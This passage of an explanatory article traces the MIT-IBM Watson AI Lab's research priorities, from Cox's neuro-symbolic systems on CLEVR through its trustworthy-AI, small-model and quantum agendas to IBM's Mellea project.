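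Cox also credited the ten-year commitment, which gave people time to form relationships, and the problems IBM brought. According to Cox, one MIT professor said IBM steered him towards interesting questions. In Cox's experience, solving a company's problem often produces insights general enough to matter scientifically. The move to industry needn't be permanent, because researchers can leave the lab with a record that helps them win faculty jobs.

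The pandemic was a rough test of Cox's point about working side by side. The lab's staff worked remotely for the whole 2020–2021 academic year, and MIT reported that this had minimal impact. But the lab produced 30 joint papers that year, down from about 50 the year before, judging by MIT's rounded totals. The drop loosely fits Cox's view, but papers come out months after the work, and the pandemic disrupted much else.

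Money must also be a large part of the explanation. IBM's pledge would have kept most collaborations going for ten years, regardless of who sat where. The early renewal in 2026 is better evidence that the lab worked for both sides.

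## The research priorities the leaders set

The founders chose four areas of research in 2017, according to the founding announcement:

- AI algorithms: systems that can do more than one specialised task, keep learning, and manage with little data.
- The physics of AI: new materials, devices and designs for AI hardware, and the overlap between quantum computing and machine learning.
- Applications to industry: mainly health care and cybersecurity, since IBM had the headquarters of both businesses in Kendall Square.
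- Shared prosperity: the economic effects of AI, and ways to spread its benefits to more people, countries and companies.

The aims in the announcement that came closest to trustworthy AI were protecting medical data and encouraging the ethical use of AI, though it didn't use the word "trustworthy". Quantum computing was included from the start, but only as part of one research area. Cox later told IBM Research that the early quantum projects were few and mostly theoretical.

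The less obviously commercial areas produced work too. In physics, researchers built a network of tiny resistors that moves protons 10,000 times faster than biological synapses work, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Chandrakasan, the MIT chair, worked on a project that used AI to design smaller AI chips. In shared prosperity, researchers studied the cost of automating jobs that involve vision. They found more than 400 tasks that AI could take over, but most weren't yet worth automating.

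### Cox's case against relying on deep learning alone

Cox made this broad agenda more specific when he became IBM director. In February 2018 he told Xconomy that the lab needed to invent new paradigms, because deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) did not produce a human understanding of the world. A system might recognise a dog from the texture of its fur without being able to identify the dog's parts, describe how they move or predict what the dog might do next. He wanted to combine deep learning with classical AI, in which IBM was strong, and to borrow ideas from neuroscience.

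He also had a practical complaint. Deep learning needed huge amounts of carefully labelled data, and many business problems don't come with much.

Around the start of 2020, he also raised the problem of rare events in Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence. Here's how it works*. His colleagues at a self-driving software company had once found a photo of a traffic light on fire. A human driver can work out that the light is no longer reliable and that other drivers may be confused, but a neural network trained only on working lights has little basis for doing so.

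The lab's first-anniversary statement, published by the conference organiser RE-WORK (2018), added that attackers could trick AI systems into making mistakes and that the systems could rarely explain their decisions. This is the earliest clear outline of what the lab came to call trustworthy AI.

The lab's first batch of projects included tools for explaining AI. IBM's Pin-Yu Chen and MIT's Luca Daniel developed ways to certify a neural network's robustness, which means proving mathematically that certain changes to an input, up to a given size, can't alter the network's answer.

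### How the lab's neuro-symbolic systems worked

Cox's preferred remedy was neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. In *A Glimpse of A.I.’s Future*, an Xconomy interview about the lab's first year, he said he saw in it "a glimpse of something genuinely new".

The main test was CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects with questions about them. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), Yi, Wu and colleagues, including Torralba and MIT's Josh Tenenbaum, used one neural network to turn each picture into a list of objects and another to turn each question into a short program.

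MIT lecture slides from 2020 show a small blue rubber cube, a small green rubber cylinder and a large red metal sphere. The question is whether there are as many large things as metal spheres. The program works like this:

1. Select the large objects and count them. There is one.
2. Select the spheres, keep the metal ones and count them. There is one.
3. Compare the two numbers. They match, so the answer is yes.

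The networks process images and language, and ordinary code does the logic. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. But it needed training scenes with labels for every object's properties, and 270 questions paired with the correct programs. With only 90 of those pairs, its accuracy was 74.4%.

Tenenbaum's group removed most of this labelling the following year. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) described a system that learned colours, shapes and the meanings of questions from pictures paired with questions and answers. Its vision network represented each object as a vector, a string of numbers that captures the object's appearance and surroundings, instead of writing down a definite list of properties as before. The system also learned a vector for each concept, such as "cube" or "red".

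To decide whether an object is a cube, the system compares the two:

P(cube) = σ((s − γ)/τ)

Here *s* is the similarity between the object's shape vector and the vector for "cube". The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets where the cut-off falls, and τ sets how sharp it is.

The program then works with these probabilities. Selecting the cubes in a scene of three objects might give 0.98, 0.01 and 0.02, meaning the first is almost certainly a cube. The next step, such as finding what is to the left of the cube, uses those numbers.

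Using probabilities also made training possible, because a small change in the vision network then produced a small change in the final answer. The researchers could therefore trace errors back through the program and adjust the network. The language network learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever its program led to the right answer. Training began with questions about single objects, then moved to relations between objects and finally to more complex questions.

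### What the 2019 result showed

The big advantage was in how little data the system needed. Mao and colleagues compared it with two leading rivals, MAC and TbD:

| System | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

The system used 5,000 images and 100,000 questions, while other models trained on 70,000 images and 700,000 questions, according to MIT News' *Teaching machines to reason about what they see*. The researchers had also trained the system's object detector beforehand on 4,000 scenes with boxes marking the objects.

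MAC, a neural network that learned without example programs, did almost as well as the hybrid when trained on the full data. So Digital Trends was wrong to describe this kind of question as "next to impossible" for the best neural networks. The argument for the hybrid was that it needed less data and made its reasoning visible.

The second point mattered because a system can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yi and colleagues found that an earlier rival system often produced long, incorrect programs that happened to give correct answers. With a symbolic program, a person can check which objects the system selected at each step. This approach to trustworthy AI was to build a system whose reasoning people could follow, whereas Torralba's debugging project involved looking for explanations inside ordinary networks.

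Oliva seems to have been closer to Torralba's view. In VentureBeat's *Top minds in machine learning predict where AI is going in 2020*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd recalled that Oliva had scolded her for calling a neural network a black box.

The hybrid was only partly transparent. A person could see that it had classified an object as red, but the vectors behind that decision were no easier to interpret than those in other networks. The researchers also had to define the program's basic operations in advance. On real photographs, the system performed only about as well as existing neural networks.

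Jacob Andreas, now the lab's MIT lead for AI, told MIT News in 2019 that the study was a strong argument for returning to symbolic programs.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) extended the approach to video, 3D scenes and robots. In their scheme, an action such as "put left of" has a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding the object), a result (the object is to the left of another) and a network that controls the movement. A robot can combine the action with colours and shapes that the system learned from pictures.

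But the field and the lab both mostly moved towards large models trained on very broad data. The hybrid idea survived at the lab partly as language models that use other software. By 2024, for example, Chuchu Fan's group at MIT was using general language models to translate instructions for robots into formal logic, a job for which the 2019 team had to train a special network. A planning algorithm checked and improved the plans.

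### Trust, scale and reasoning

In November 2020 the lab ran a three-part online series called "AI We Can Trust; AI We Can Scale; AI We Can Reason With". MIT counted about 350,000 views. The lab presented trust, scale and reasoning as problems that kept companies from making full use of AI, so it now treated trust as a condition for selling AI as well as a scientific problem.

Reasoning was the theme closest to Cox's original case. One of the lab's two large "signature" projects that year combined deep learning with symbolic programs, in the hope that AI agents could build on their experience. On the theme of scale, researchers worked on reducing the computation needed to analyse video on smartphones.

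One of the trust projects examined the side effects of differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or statistics to protect individuals. The researchers wanted to know whether a company that improved privacy this way could make less fair decisions because it relied on the altered data.

### The directors' annual messages

Cox and Oliva introduced each annual report with a joint message. In the 2021–2022 report, they wrote about speeding up a "lab to market" pipeline with help from corporate members. They had added 30 projects, bringing the total to more than 80.

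That year's project map listed "Trusted AI" separately. The lab was studying racial bias in US housing credit and ways to share private data safely. David Sontag and Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT were working with IBM researchers on systems that hand a decision to a person when the system's confidence is low. The team planned to test this on radiology data and teach people when to overrule the AI. The lab's work on trustworthy AI had grown from resisting attacks and explaining decisions to include fairness, privacy and when AI should defer to people.

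In the next message, which came after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous, Cox and Oliva wrote that the lab had put more of its resources into generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The lab said its neuro-symbolic work continued, including a project to build an artificial cyberattacker for testing defences.

Oliva's own project that year aimed to improve the trustworthiness of models that handle several kinds of data. Her team trained video models entirely on synthetic data, which can avoid some of the privacy and copyright problems of real footage. The team also built a system that produced tennis commentary at Wimbledon in 2023. This showed the technology was useful, but fluent commentary isn't much evidence that a model is trustworthy.

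In their 2023–2024 report, the directors listed "fairness, reliability, efficiency, and trustworthiness" as their aims. They also said that a significant part of the lab's research had improved Granite, IBM's family of language models, and watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Gil was still IBM chair in that report, so Raghavan must have succeeded him between then and October 2025.

The clearest link between trustworthy AI and IBM's products was a calibration method from Maohao Shen, an MIT doctoral student. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Shen's method adjusts a language model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely. The lab says IBM has used the method in developing its models, but the lab's report doesn't include figures for how much more reliable IBM's Granite models became.

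Chen and Daniel's robustness research also continued. With Irene Ko, another doctoral student, they studied robustness guarantees that rely on adding random noise to inputs. Ko found that one such technique made networks significantly less fair across the classes they sorted inputs into, so the directors' four aims can evidently conflict.

Much of the other work on language models aimed to make them more efficient. Song Han of MIT and Chuang Gan of IBM stored a model's numbers in a more compact form, which in one case cut the model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed. Han pointed out that companies could then run models on their own machines and keep their data private.

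### Small models and company needs

By October 2025, most of the lab's projects that year supported IBM products, corporate members or real-world applications, according to MIT. Raghavan, then the lab's IBM chair, called for "useful and efficient intelligence", meaning models that companies could easily adapt to particular jobs. Cox said small, specialised models were having an outsized effect, especially in combination. He also gave the lab's research great credit for helping IBM develop its language models. Several of the lab's projects contributed to Granite Vision, a compact model for reading documents.

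Cox later told IBM Research why he prefers small models. He argued that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could do what had taken 70 billion a year earlier. A lead in building the most capable models is expensive and brief, so he thinks competing for it eventually becomes foolish. This argument is convenient for IBM, whose Granite models are mostly small, and it matters less to customers who need the most capable model immediately.

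The 2025 statement raises the worry that company needs are narrowing the research, but IBM already influenced the choice of projects in the lab's early days. Cox told Xconomy then that the lab relied "heavily" on people in IBM's business units when choosing proposals, though he insisted that they were looking for hard problems and not just profits. MIT also used "real-world applications" broadly, including language models and AI hardware, so a project could fit the description and still be basic research.

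Some good examples support Cox's reply that practical problems often yield general insights. Ji Lin, one of Han's students, started by shrinking vision models to fit on tiny chips in household devices. Lin found that large language models had the same memory bottleneck, and much of the work applied to them too. One result nearly doubled a language model's speed.

In another project, a member company wanted to design new materials but had little labelled data. The lab's researchers developed a system that learned rules for building material structures, much like the grammar of a language. For one dataset, this cut the number of training examples needed by more than half. The method is not limited to that company's materials.

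Other projects had narrower benefits. One improved a member's supply forecasts and was predicted to save it more than $20 million a year if fully adopted. Another measured blood vessels to help doctors choose the right stent size (a stent is a tube that holds a vessel open). Its measurements were within half a millimetre in 84% of normal images. That was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the lab noted that a fraction of a millimetre can determine whether a procedure succeeds.

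These examples support Cox's claim, but they can't show what the researchers would have discovered if they had been freer to choose their problems. The lab's choice of topics is probably a better test. Of the founding research areas, shared prosperity had the least obvious use for a paying company, and none of the three areas the lab adopted in 2026 corresponds to it.

### The 2026 agenda

The new areas are AI, algorithms and quantum computing. In AI, the lab plans to work on small, modular language models, new ways of computing and systems for businesses. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing described "reliability, transparency, and trust" as essential in those business systems. Trustworthy AI therefore remains part of the lab's plans, but now mainly as a requirement for business products.

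The algorithms area covers the mathematics of machine learning and optimisation. It also includes equations that describe changing physical systems, which could improve forecasts of weather and air turbulence. In quantum computing, the lab will look for algorithms that help with problems in chemistry, biology and materials science.

Gambetta, the IBM chair, wants researchers to rethink models, algorithms and whole systems for a time when AI and quantum computers work together. Huttenlocher said the wider scope fitted his college's mission of advancing computing across disciplines. Oliva focused more on the lab's effect on its field, and noted that hundreds of students had contributed to the lab's publications.

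Cox told IBM Research that an ordinary processor is hard to beat for most tasks, but that quantum computers could solve certain important problems that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. IBM plans to deliver an error-correcting quantum computer by 2029. Some of the lab's new algorithms presumably won't be useful until such a machine exists.

All of these are aims, and the first projects under the new agenda were due to start only in September 2026. The lab's record so far is easier to measure. By October 2025, its papers had more than 128,000 citations and an h-index of 162, meaning that 162 of them had each been cited at least 162 times. By April 2026, the lab had produced more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and funded over 500 students and postdocs. MIT also counted 61 patent disclosures, up from 54 the previous October. These figures measure the lab's output and how often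 its papers were cited, but they don't measure whether its AI became more trustworthy.

### Making language models more like software

Cox's most specific hope for trustworthy AI is to make language models as reliable as ordinary software. Programmers can usually count on software to behave consistently. They can use a component without knowing how it works inside, and sometimes they can prove that a program will do what it should. A prompt in plain English has none of these properties, and it may stop working when a developer switches to another model.

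IBM's Mellea project is an attempt to restore some of that discipline. It gives programmers a layer of code between their software and the language model. For example, before a company's chatbot sends an answer to a customer, the program can call a function that checks the answer for hallucinations, or claims the model has made up. The function might use a language model to judge the answer, or switch on an adapter, a small add-on that prepares the model for this task. Granite Libraries are collections of these functions.

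The programmer doesn't need to know which method the function uses, so IBM could replace the method with a better or cheaper one without anyone having to rewrite the chatbot.

Mellea resembles the neuro-symbolic systems of 2018 and 2019 in that ordinary code controls the steps and a neural network supplies the judgements. Mellea can make a hallucination check easier to use and replace, but the model doing the check can also make mistakes, so the answer may still be wrong. Cox gave no error rates in the interview and didn't say how much of Mellea came from the joint lab and how much from IBM's own researchers.
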